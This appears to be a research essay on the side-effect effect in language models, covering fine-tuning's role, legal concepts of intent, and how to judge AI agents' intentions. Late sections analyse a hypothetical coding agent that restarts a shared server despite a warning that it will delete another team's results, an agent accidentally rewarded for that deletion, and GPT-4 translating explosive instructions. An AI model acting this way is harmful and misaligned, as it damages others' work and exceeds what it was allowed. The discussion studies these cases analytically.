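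The models resembled each other more when they shared pretraining than when they shared fine-tuning instructions. On a measure where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instructions scored 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that fine-tuning mostly affects how they show up. However, 0.10 is still a weak grouping, and the two pretrained models differ in design as well as in training text. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned.

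The side-effect scores group by model family, with both fine-tuned Llamas at about 1.6 or 1.7 and all three Gemmas above 3. But models from one company share both pretraining and fine-tuning methods, so this grouping can't show which of the two matters.

Fine-tuning may have amplified a latent pattern, or the pretrained models may already have had the asymmetry at full strength, hidden by their difficulty in giving ratings. If they already had it, fine-tuning taught them to answer the question without changing how they judge. Showing a pretrained model a few examples of the format should then make the asymmetry appear, as it did with Mistral's certainty effect.

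Alternatively, fine-tuning may have introduced the asymmetry. Developers train chatbots to take harm seriously and to refuse requests that could lead to it. A model with this training might give a high intentionality rating whenever a question mentions a baby's death, whatever the agent had in mind. If so, the asymmetry should be larger for violent stories than for minor losses, and it should shrink if the developer leaves examples about harm out of the fine-tuning data.

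Fine-tuned models' answers also vary less, which could by itself widen a small gap. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. The pretrained model gave the same answer at least two-thirds of the time on 17.8% of the questions. That share rose to 35.8% after training on example answers and to 51.5% by the end of fine-tuning.

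To see how decisiveness could matter, suppose that Llama 8B only gave ratings of 0 or 10. The pretrained model's averages of 5.59 for harm and 5.35 for help would mean that it chose 10 about 56% of the time for harm and 53.5% for help. Dividing the temperature by about six would raise the averages to 8.15 and 7.06, widening the gap from 0.24 to about 1.1 without changing which answer the model favours. The new gap would be more than two-thirds of the real score of 1.60.

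The same calculation doesn't work for Mistral and Gemma. Their average ratings before fine-tuning were below 5, so greater decisiveness would have lowered them, but fine-tuning raised their harm ratings to 8 or above. Decisiveness might explain much of Llama's asymmetry, but it can't be the general explanation.

These explanations are compatible, and another finding may help explain why some models show a stronger asymmetry than people do. Liu and colleagues trained models on survey answers from two groups that disagreed, varying the share from each group. On the questions covered by the training, the models favoured the larger group's answers by even more than their share of the data. A model fine-tuned mostly on verdicts that follow the human pattern might therefore learn an exaggerated version of it. In the study, the exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering,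 so it would be worth having models reason before judging the side-effect stories too.

All the side-effect ratings come from one form of prompt. Vo and colleagues found that only about a quarter of strong preferences in four fine-tuned models persisted when they put the same choice in everyday settings. The preferences that persisted were more likely to match the pretrained model's top answer. An asymmetry that persisted through many rewordings would therefore more plausibly have been learned in pretraining.

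### Separating example answers from preferences

Fine-tuning usually has at least two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The side-effect study compares models only before and after the whole process, so it can't show which part produced the asymmetry.

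Itzhak and colleagues say that the fine-tuned Mistral was trained only with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. If the version in the side-effect study was trained the same way, its rise from 0.06 to 1.67 means that a model can acquire the asymmetry without preference training.

Evidence on when related tendencies appear in training is mixed. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) gave models messages in which a user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless and a harmful task. Each message stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Pretrained models gave the two results roughly equal probability, but most fine-tuned models gave more to the one that led to the harmless task. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, which has public checkpoints from each training stage, this bias was absent after supervised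 fine-tuning and appeared with DPO.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite for opinions on topics such as immigration. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, in one case raising the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. DPO on a standard dataset then changed the probabilities by no more than 0.13 on the three topics the paper tabulates, although another preference method changed one probability by 0.27.

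The content of the comparisons may explain the difference. In the dataset that Bhatia and colleagues used, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, so the model could learn little about values from them. When the researchers built pairs that differed clearly in values, preference training could change the models' positions. The OLMo model that acquired the tilt had learned from comparisons of chat replies, whereas Nguyen found no tilt at any stage in a sister model that learned from comparisons of reasoning quality. Preference training might therefore create or strengthen the side-effect asymmetry only if the preferred answers treat harm differently from the rejected ones.

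The quickest test would be to give the side-effect stories to the published copies of OLMo 3 from every training stage. But as Liu and colleagues point out, each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so testing a single sequence of stages can't separate one stage's effect from the effects of earlier ones. For example, DPO might seem to have a large effect only because supervised fine-tuning had prepared the model for it.

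A better experiment would start with one pretrained model, give it a basic round of supervised fine-tuning, and then make four copies:

- **Copy A** gets no further training.
- **Copy B** gets more supervised fine-tuning, on the preferred answers from a set of comparisons about how an assistant should behave.
- **Copy C** gets DPO on the same preferred answers, paired with the rejected ones.
- **Copy D** gets DPO on comparisons that have nothing to do with harm, such as better and worse solutions to mathematical problems.

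If copy A already had the asymmetry, that would show that preference training isn't necessary to produce it. If B and C both had a larger asymmetry than A, by about the same amount, the content of the preferred answers would matter more than the comparisons. If only C had a larger one, the contrast with rejected answers would be causing the increase. Copy D would show whether DPO increases the asymmetry regardless of what the comparisons are about, perhaps by making the model more decisive.

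The experiment should use new stories in several wordings, include clear cases of intended and accidental outcomes, and record the probability of every rating. It also needs several runs with different random settings, because Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases nearly vanished in one run and were strong in another. Repeating the experiment with a second pretrained model would show how much the asymmetry depends on pretraining.

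People would have to write the example answers. Developers often use answers written by another chatbot, and Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on such answers can pick up the other model's preferences even when the training text contains no questions of opinion. If the chatbot had been through preference training, copy A could inherit the effects.

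## Whether an AI system should reproduce or correct the asymmetry

If fine-tuning creates or strengthens the asymmetry, developers can probably weaken it too, so they have to decide whether they should. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the asymmetry as a bias to remove and calls the pretrained models "unbiased" because they rate harm and help about the same. But equal ratings aren't necessarily correct, since a program that rated every story at random would also rate harm and help about the same on average.

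### The argument for correction

A developer who wants to remove the asymmetry could argue as follows:

1. Whether someone brought about an outcome intentionally depends only on how their mind was related to it and how much control they had over it.
2. The two chairmen are alike in both respects. Each foresees the side effect, could prevent it, isn't aiming at it and doesn't care about it.
3. So either both chairmen brought about the side effect intentionally, or neither did.
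4. A system that assesses conduct should give accurate verdicts.
5. So it should give both chairmen the same verdict.

Alicke and Nadelhoffer would accept premise 1, that only mind and control matter, which is why they think blame distorts people's judgments. Knobe would reject it because he thinks people expect different attitudes towards harm and help, so the same indifference can justify different verdicts.

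Holton would also resist the argument, because only the chairman who harms the environment knowingly disregards a norm. If disregarding a norm is a fact about the chairman's mind, the two chairmen aren't alike. If it isn't, something besides mind and control matters. The conclusion doesn't follow in either case.

On Uttich and Lombrozo's account, readers may also have no good reason to believe that the chairmen are alike (premise 2). A writer can stipulate that they are, but someone who assesses real conduct has to infer people's aims from their actions, and approving a polluting program reveals more about a person's priorities than approving a clean one. A system that always gave both chairmen the same verdict would ignore this evidence. Still, the evidence doesn't show that the first chairman was trying to cause pollution.

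Almost everyone would agree that an assessor should be accurate (premise 4), and the argument for reproducing the asymmetry starts from the same idea.

### Which verdict to change

Even if the argument for correction succeeds, it doesn't establish what rating the harm and help cases should share. The fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B gave average ratings of 9.92 for harm and 6.09 for help. Lowering the harm rating to 6.09, raising the help rating to 9.92, or moving both to 0 would each bring the asymmetry score to zero, but the resulting models would give very different answers about whether foreseen side effects are intentional.

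Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, describe a "clinical" concept of intentionality, which they say prevails in law and philosophy. It requires the agent to know about the outcome and to want it or otherwise favour it. Both chairmen know about the outcome but don't favour it, so neither acts intentionally. A correction based on this concept should lower the rating for harm. Someone who thinks that knowingly bringing about an important outcome is enough for intentionality would raise the rating for help instead.

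If developers lower the harm rating, residents of a polluted town who consult the model will read that the chairman did not harm their environment intentionally, and many will take this as an excuse. If developers raise the help rating instead, the model will classify a benefit he cared nothing about as one he brought about intentionally.

A developer who corrects a model, by layer patching or otherwise, therefore needs a target for each rating as well as for the gap between the ratings. The corrected model should still rate an outcome that someone wanted as more intentional than one they only foresaw.

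### The argument for reproduction

The opposing argument is that "intentionally" means what competent speakers use it to mean, and most of them apply it to the chairman's harm but not to his help. On this view, a system that calls the harm unintentional is either wrong or using the word in an unusual sense. The unusual sense will mislead readers, who may conclude, for example, that the chairman didn't know what the program would do.

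Malle and Nelson (2003), in *Judging Mens Rea*, take a similar position on law. *Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a crime requires. Malle and Nelson propose defining terms such as "intention" by studying what ordinary people mean by them, instead of relying on theoretical argument and the debaters' own intuitions. A practical reason to do this is that, as Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde point out, citizens may misread the law and question its verdicts if its words don't mean what they expect.

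Arguments of this kind need a further assumption because, as Iijima and Ota point out, competence with a concept doesn't guarantee true beliefs. They mention one possible assumption, that the concept of intentional action exists to serve social life, so any theory of intentional action should respect the socially accepted norms for using it.

This is a reasonable assumption for a word like "intentionally". People who called whales fish were wrong because whales turned out to be mammals, but it is hard to imagine a discovery that would show that nearly everyone is wrong about the chairman. The critics could still show that ordinary usage is inconsistent. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde note an apparent inconsistency in that people seem to require a desire for the outcome when a side effect is good but not when it is bad.

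Disagreement among competent speakers is a bigger difficulty. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde argue that the law could adopt the ordinary concept only if people shared one and applied it systematically. They cite Cushman and Mele, who counted "two and a half" ordinary concepts of intentional action, and Lanteri, who counted more. In the German survey, almost 10% denied that the harm was intentional. Denial was much more common among 59 French lawyers in another study by Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, where only 59% called the harm intentional and 21% called the help intentional.

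Some of the dissenters may have misread the story. But if the rest use "intentionally" only for what someone wants or aims at, a model that calls the harm intentional will mislead them into thinking that the chairman was trying to damage the environment. Following the majority therefore reduces the number of misled readers, but not to zero.

GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 called the harm intentional every time, so they reproduced the majority's usage but not the disagreement among people. This isn't necessarily a fault in a system that is talking to a reader, since a person who uses a word in its most common sense doesn't switch to a rarer one every tenth time. But someone who asks the same model about the chairman several times probably won't discover that people disagree, as they may well do by asking several friends.

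### Intention in criminal law

Law is a hard case for both arguments because legal terms should make sense to the public, but courts should also treat people with the same state of mind alike. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal codes, distinguishes four states of mind instead of relying on a single idea of intention. The table applies these four to versions of the chairman story.

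| State of mind | What it means for a harmful result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result is the person's conscious aim | The chairman starts the program in order to harm the environment |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | He knows that the program will harm the environment but wants only profit |
| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He hears that serious harm is quite possible and goes ahead without good reason |
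| Negligently | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | He never reads the safety report that any careful chairman would have read |

For recklessness and negligence, the person must also fall far below the standard of conduct or care that the situation requires.

Under the Code, "intentionally" means purposely. In this sense, Knobe's chairman harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally. The same is true of the chairman who helped it. Purpose and knowledge apply equally to good and bad results, but recklessness and negligence apply only to bad ones, because they involve an unjustifiable risk of harm.

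A person can often be guilty of an offence without having acted purposely. When the definition of an offence doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code accepts purpose, knowledge or recklessness. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* calls the difference between intent and knowledge "narrow but nonetheless distinct", and adds that knowledge is enough for liability in most cases. A system that uses the Code's definitions therefore doesn't excuse the chairman by saying that he didn't act intentionally, as long as it also says that he acted knowingly.

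English law draws the line differently for murder. The leading case, the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), concerned a man who lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution did not argue that he had wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury they could find the intention required for murder if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury.

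The House of Lords held that this direction blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. It said the right test was whether the father had foreseen serious injury as virtually certain, since "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". Lord Steyn, who gave the main opinion, added that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law.

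*Not as Bad as Painted?* (Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues, 2020) explains that German law also recognises forms of intent in which a person foresees a harmful side effect without wanting it. Suppose a chairman knows his program is virtually certain to kill someone, but he cares only about profit. If someone dies, he has killed knowingly but not purposely under the American code, while an English jury could find that he had the intention needed for murder. A model that answers only "yes" or "no" when asked whether he killed intentionally will be right under one of these two systems and wrong under the other.

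### Judges and the severity of harm

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde found that even professional judges apply the concept of intention differently depending on whether a side effect is good or bad. They tested 36 judges in France, where professionals decide nearly all criminal trials. The judges had about 17 years of experience on average, and each read both versions of the chairman story in random order. Of these judges, 86% said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, and 11% said he intentionally helped it.

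Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde report that 78% of the judges gave different answers to the two versions, even though each judge had seen both. This counts against the idea that the asymmetry is an oversight people would correct if they compared the cases. But about two-thirds of the invited judges didn't take part. The researchers also didn't ask participants to answer as if they were in court, so the judges may have used "intentionally" in its everyday sense rather than the legal sense they might use at work.

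Prochownik and colleagues don't think that a difference between judgments of harm and help has to be a problem for the law, because courts don't need to decide whether a defendant intentionally did good. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, who had anticipated this reply, worry that some judges or jurors require only knowledge for intention, while others also require the defendant to have wanted the harm. Two defendants with the same state of mind could then receive different verdicts. A model that switches between these senses of intention from one case to the next would cause the same unfairness.

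Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde also asked whether judges see more intention when the harm is worse. Such a severity effect would be harder to defend than the original asymmetry, because whether someone broke a vase intentionally would then depend partly on how much the vase was worth. The effect would also conflict with the basic principle of criminal law that courts should assess a defendant's state of mind separately from the harmful act.

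In their second experiment, 32 other judges read about the mayor of a beach town who approves a new road to improve traffic and doesn't care about the environment. In the mild version, the construction temporarily disturbs the animals in the area, and in the severe version, the animals die. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average agreement that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment was 3.3 in the mild version and 5.2 in the severe one.

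This result is a problem for norm-based accounts, because the mayor breaks the same norm against harming the environment in both versions. Knobe's account could explain it, since people presumably expect stronger opposition to killing animals than to disturbing them. The mayor's indifference would then be further from the expected attitude when the animals die. But the account would also imply that the price of a vase can affect whether someone broke it intentionally.

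Prochownik and colleagues suspected a simpler explanation. Some judges may have thought that temporarily disturbing the animals didn't harm the environment, so the mayor couldn't have harmed it intentionally. The researchers repeated the experiment in Germany with 80 advanced law students and 80 people without legal training.

| Group | Mild version | Severe version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
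| Law students | 4.20 | 4.95 | 0.75 |
| Law students, without those who saw no harm | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| People without legal training | 4.48 | 6.00 | 1.52 |

*Average agreement that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment, from 1 to 7.*

The students' difference was smaller than the French judges' and only just significant on a one-sided test. It was no longer significant after the researchers excluded five students who had said that the mild version involved no harm. But the researchers could exclude only people who had given low ratings, and all five had read the mild version, so excluding them was bound to shrink the difference. The remaining difference of 0.45 points has a margin of error of about 0.85 either way, so the data can't show whether the effect had disappeared. The absence of harm also fails to explain the difference among people without legal training, because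 only one of them denied intention for that reason and excluding that person changed little.

Prochownik and colleagues' second experiment was a better test because both versions of its four new stories were clearly harmful. In one, a chief physician tests a new drug, and the patients lose either 10% of their hearing or all of it. Neither the 194 law students nor the 200 other participants saw significantly more intention in the severe versions. But they rated the harm as only slightly greater in those versions, by 0.3 points among the students and 0.4 among the others, so the stories may have been too similar to reveal an effect. A follow-up, *How Much Harm Does It Take?* (2025), widened the difference in perceived harm and still found no severity effect in legal experts or laypeople.

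The evidence for a severity effect among legal experts is therefore weak. It comes mainly from one small experiment with one story, in which the mild outcome was barely harmful. The judges' answers about harm and help differed by much more, and these later studies give no reason to doubt that difference.

### Reporting the parts separately

A system could report what the person was aiming at, what they foresaw, what attitude they had towards the outcome, and whether they broke a norm, instead of choosing between "intentionally" and "unintentionally". People combine these facts when they use either word, and those who disagree about the word could still agree on most of the facts.

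An AI system should report the severity of an outcome separately from the person's mental state. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) explains that people's judgments about blame and punishment depend heavily on outcomes. It cites research by Kneer and Machery, who found that severe harm leads people to infer more carelessness, and also to favour harsher penalties even when the perceived carelessness is the same. It can be reasonable to punish someone more for doing more damage, but the damage doesn't change what the person was thinking beforehand.

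The system should also keep its prediction of what people would say apart from its own verdict. The chairman case could then look like this:

| | Program harms the environment | Program helps the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Profit. The harm is neither his goal nor a means to it | Profit. The benefit is neither his goal nor a means to it |
| Foresight | His vice-president told him that the harm would happen | His vice-president told him that the benefit would happen |
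| Attitude | He says he doesn't care, and he accepted the harm for the sake of profit | He says he doesn't care, and he had no conflict to resolve |
| Norm | He broke the ordinary norm against knowingly harming the environment. The story mentions no law | He broke no norm by helping, though people may expect him to care |
| Outcome | Harm of unknown severity | Benefit of unknown size |
| What people would say | Most would say "intentionally" (82% in Manhattan, 90.5% in Germany) | Most would not (23% and 7.5% said "intentionally") |
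| Verdict | He knowingly harmed the environment but wasn't trying to | He knowingly helped the environment but wasn't trying to |

The verdicts treat the two chairmen alike, as the argument for correction requires, but the table still shows the differences that might justify unequal treatment. Someone who accepts Holton's account can point to the broken norm, and someone who accepts Uttich and Lombrozo's can point to what the chairman gave up for profit. The verdict also doesn't mislead readers about whether he knew what would happen.

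If someone insists on knowing whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", the system can answer that he did if knowingly causing harm is enough, and that he didn't if the word requires him to have wanted or aimed at the harm. This answer is longer than "yes", but the reader can see from it what the disagreement is about.

Models can answer differently when asked for a prediction than when asked for a verdict. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about people who witness a crime, with the offender ranging from a stranger to a relative. The models usually answered that reporting the crime was right but were much less likely to predict that people would report it. In one example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting a best friend for burglary was right but that people don't do it. The models' answers about what they would do themselves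 mostly matched their answers about what was right.

The paper treats this divergence between the models' decisions and their predictions as a weakness, because the decisions take less account of relationships. But it is useful for an assessor to be able to separate the two. A model that can predict how people will act may still be poor at predicting how they will judge the chairman, so developers would need to check those predicted judgments against surveys.

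Splitting the verdict into parts doesn't guarantee that each part is unbiased. *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, by Strohmaier and Kneer, reports five experiments with 1,446 people. Participants judged that morally bad company directors had acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than good ones who caused the same kind of side effect. Legal professionals did too. A model that has learned from human judgments might therefore overstate what a bad person knew, and the bias would be harder to notice because "he knew" sounds like a plain fact.

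Even deciding whether someone broke a rule can involve moral judgment. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) gave 127 students on an Irish law course stories about rules with good or bad purposes. In one, a family forbids its members to touch outsiders, either to avoid a dangerous infection or to protect its "racial purity". Students rated on a 7-point scale whether someone had broken the rule. When the rule's purpose was good, ratings were about 2 points higher if the person had gone against that purpose. When the purpose was bad, the increase was only 0.35 points and not statistically significant.

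An assessor should therefore report separately whether the conduct broke the wording of a rule and whether the rule was good. For example, it could report that the executive in Nazi Germany broke the racial law and that the law was unjust. In Flanagan and colleagues' later experiments, people who had time to reflect followed the wording more closely than people under time pressure. It would be worth testing whether models also follow the wording more closely when they reason before making the assessment.

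Developers can check the separate lines by changing "harm" to "help" and comparing the results. The lines about the norm and the outcome should change, but those about the chairman's aim and foresight should not. Each line could have its own asymmetry score. Hiding the actual outcome from the model would be a less complete check, because the model can already tell from the vice-president's warning whether the expected side effect is good or bad. It would still prevent the model from using the final damage as evidence of what the chairman knew.

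Readers may also have trouble using the separate lines. According to Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, most studies find that people without legal training struggle to tell the legal states of mind apart, and that standard jury instructions help little. A reader could see "knowingly" and still remember that the system called the harm intentional. Short explanations, such as "he knew this would happen but wasn't trying to make it happen", may work better than legal terms, but researchers would have to test this.

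### Simulating, advising and assessing

When researchers use a model to simulate participants, it should reproduce the asymmetry even if the asymmetry is a mistake, because the purpose is to find out what people would say. A model that developers had corrected to remove the asymmetry would therefore be unsuitable. So would a model that always gives the majority answer, because it wouldn't reproduce the disagreement among people.

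*Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate models' moral reasoning, describes new benchmarks that test whether models capture the range of moral opinion in a population instead of settling on one answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which studies decisions about allocating scarce resources, found that models can match people in clear cases but differ sharply from them in contested ones. A model that matches people's judgments about the chairman story might therefore fail to match them on the more divisive story of the mayor's street furniture.

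A user who wants advice may need a prediction, an assessment or both. If a manager asks how employees will react to a plan that increases profits but lengthens their commutes, the useful answer is that many will say she made their lives worse intentionally, even if she didn't want to. Telling her that side effects are never intentional would leave her unprepared for their anger.

Another user might ask whether a neighbour is intentionally waking the baby by drilling every morning. The neighbour knows about the baby but wants to finish his kitchen. A simple "yes" could suggest that he is acting out of spite, and a simple "no" could suggest that he doesn't know about the problem. A better answer is that he knows the drilling wakes the baby and does it anyway, but nothing suggests he wants the baby awake. The user can then ask him to start later instead of accusing him of harassment.

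The case for correction is strongest when a system assesses conduct and its verdict affects someone's job, reputation or legal position, or determines what happens to an AI agent. For example, a company might use a model to review its managers, one of whom reorganises the night shift to save money, knowing this will reduce accidents but increase overtime. If the model reproduces the asymmetry, it will record that he intentionally increased overtime but not that he intentionally reduced accidents, and over many decisions his record would attribute the bad side effects to him and the good ones to luck.

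The company might reply that he deserves no credit for a benefit he didn't care about. That may be true, and the model should record his indifference, but it should describe his knowledge and aims the same way whether the result is good or bad. If the company's rules penalise "intentional" harm, they should specify whether knowingly causing harm is enough, and the model should apply that definition to everyone. If the rules don't define the word, the model should report that the verdict depends on its meaning and leave the choice to the people responsible for the rules.

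## How a model should judge the conduct of AI agents, including its own

An assessor judging an AI agent can't assume that it has aims or attitudes. The assessor has to know what would count as an AI agent intending something before asking whether the agent caused a side effect intentionally.

### A definition that can apply to a machine

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining intention by comparing the agent's action with an alternative. The agent intended to cause an outcome if the alternative would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed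 anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

The same test works for a coding agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Suppose the agent can finish a job only by restarting a shared server, and a log contains a warning that the restart will delete another team's unsaved results. The agent assigns 10 points to finishing the job and no value to anything else.

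| Guaranteed even if the agent waits | Value of restarting | Value of waiting | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job gets finished | 10 | 10 | It intended to finish the job |
| The other team loses its results | 10 | 0 | It did not intend the loss |

If the restart instead rescues the other team's frozen program, the numbers stay the same, so the agent did not intend the rescue either. The definition therefore cannot produce the asymmetry. Regret also makes no difference under the definition. If the agent valued the loss at −3, restarting would be worth 7, and the loss would still be unintended. But people are less willing to call harm intentional when the chairman regrets it.

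The conclusion changes if the agent gains anything from deleting the results. Suppose its developers accidentally reward free disk space, so that the deletion is worth 1 extra point. Restarting is now worth 11 points, and waiting would be as good only if it were guaranteed to bring about both the finished job and the deletion. The agent therefore intends both outcomes under Ward and colleagues' refined definition, which allows for several reasons at once.

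They built on an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define blame. An agent's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome, compared with a particular alternative, is

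δ × (N − max(c′ − c, 0)) / N

where δ is how much more likely the action made the outcome than the alternative would have, c is the cost of the action and c′ the cost of the alternative. The larger N is, the less a costly alternative works as an excuse. In the server example, the loss is certain if the agent restarts and doesn't happen if it waits, so δ is 1. If waiting has no extra cost, the agent's blameworthiness is also 1, the maximum.

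Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set praise, unlike blame, to zero for any outcome the agent did not intend. The agent therefore gets full blame for deleting the results and no praise for rescuing the program, although it intended neither. An AI assessor could do the same, judging intention alike in both cases but blaming the agent for the harm and not praising it for the help. The definitions assume this difference, on the grounds that people typically don't praise unintended outcomes, without explaining why blame and praise should differ.

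To apply either definition, developers must know what the agent values, which they usually can't observe directly in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test that checks whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. In their test of GPT-4, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

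Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have registered what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive, or that the sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

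A control could use a sentence that names the explosive but guarantees nothing. If GPT-4 also refused after that sentence, the wording would explain the change. Any behavioural test of a language model's intentions needs a control like this, because models are sensitive to wording.

### Whether models have intentions at all

Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition can apply to any system that adapts when its situation changes. They think it fits best when a system reliably pursues a goal across different situations, and they admit it is unclear how far language models do this.

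Beliefs, desires and intentions require both internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have both. They find strong evidence that models have such internal states. For example, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. A separate program could then tell from the model's internal activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

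They reach no firm conclusion about whether models have dispositions to act, and consider models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. The question depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of a goal. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a firmer conclusion about language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act. It holds that many accounts of belief and desire imply that such agents have both, though it allows that someone who ties these states closely to human psychology may disagree.

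If Goldstein and Levinstein are right, an assessor can judge what an AI agent foresaw more reliably than what it was aiming at. Foresight depends mainly on representing what will happen, and the deletion warning in the log is at least evidence that the agent had the information. But the agent may not have taken the warning into account, even though it was in its input.

An assessor can report, without settling this dispute, that the agent received the warning, restarted the server anyway, and would probably have waited if the job had already been finished. This information is useful to the people running the server whether or not the agent has a mind.

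### How people judge groups

People readily apply the word "intentionally" to agents that have no single mind. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) replaced the chairman with a company's board and later with a whole corporation. Participants rated from 0 to 8 how strongly they agreed that the group had intentionally harmed or helped the environment.

| Agent | Harm | Help | Asymmetry score |
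|---|---|---|---|
| Board that says "We don't care at all" (65 people) | 7.48 | 1.29 | 6.2 |
| Board whose members all opposed the program (102 people) | 6.94 | 3.81 | 3.1 |
| The same board, with its decision announced by a named chairman (103 people) | 7.10 | 4.38 | 2.7 |
| A corporation, ACME Inc. (206 people) | 6.79 | 4.10 | 2.7 |

To test whether people were really judging the board's individual members, Michael and Szigeti told some participants that every member had personally opposed the program and tried to stop it. About three-quarters still said that the board had harmed the environment intentionally. In a larger experiment with 411 people, the asymmetry in judgments about the board remained after the researchers statistically controlled for judgments about its members. Michael and Szigeti concluded that people treat groups as agents in their own right.

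Some participants seem to have used "intentionally" loosely. In the larger experiment, they gave members who had opposed the program an average intention rating of 5.08 across the harm and help versions, above the midpoint of the scale. If people think that someone who tried to stop a program intentionally caused its side effects, their ratings of the board may be weak evidence of whether they think it has a mind.

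The table is also a useful benchmark for AI agents. The asymmetry was largest by far when the board announced its indifference. In the other experiments, where it made no such announcement, the harm ratings were only slightly lower but the help ratings were about three times as high. An AI agent's log will usually resemble the ACME story, which mentions the expected side effect but no attitude towards it, so a score of around 3 is a better human comparison for such cases than a score of around 6. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so the missing announcement may not explain the whole difference.

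### How people judge machines

Many people blame robots, though philosophers often say that doing so makes no sense. Kneer and Stuart (2021) suggested in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* that people do this because they think AI systems can have guilty states of mind. The paper's story is about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared a human, a group and an AI-driven robot that each knowingly risked causing substantial harm. The 513 participants rated all three fairly similarly for recklessness, desire to cause harm, wrongness and blame. When given the option, participants were unwilling to say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a figurative sense, as a thermostat "knows" the temperature.

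People also blamed artificial agents *less* when the harm happened than when the outcome was neutral. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people are wary of blaming a machine for real damage because this might excuse the responsible humans. The experiment had no version with a good outcome, so it can't show whether the asymmetry applies to robots as it does to boards.

Other research finds that people judge machines more harshly than humans for the same harm. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do the same. They used crash stories from two earlier studies of people, then wrote a new one that the models could not have seen in training. In it, a vehicle kills a pedestrian when it swerves to avoid another vehicle that suddenly changes lanes.

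| Crash and question | People: machine driver | People: human driver | GPT-4: machine driver | GPT-4: human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with shared control, blame (1–10) | 7.92 | 7.42 | 9.01 | 8.30 |
| New story, blame (1–10) | 6.73 | 5.24 | 6.72 | 3.80 |

GPT-4 blamed the machine driver more than the human driver in both stories, and in the new one the difference was about twice as large as it was for people. GPT-3.5 blamed the machine more only in the new story. The comparisons were not quite like for like, because the questions in the machine versions were about both the automated driving system and its manufacturer, which had years to prevent the crash rather than the moment a human driver had.

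In four stories about crashes caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree, American participants in earlier research had rated the driverless car's action as more intentional than the human driver's, but GPT-4 rated it as less intentional, by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual explanation from both models was that driverless cars follow programmed algorithms and have no intentions or consciousness.

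So GPT-4 agreed with people that the machine deserved more blame but disagreed about its state of mind. This disagreement matters for an AI assessor, because if it relies on a general claim about what machines lack, it will give the same answer whatever the evidence. It would call the server agent's action unintentional even if the agent had restarted the server to delete the other team's results.

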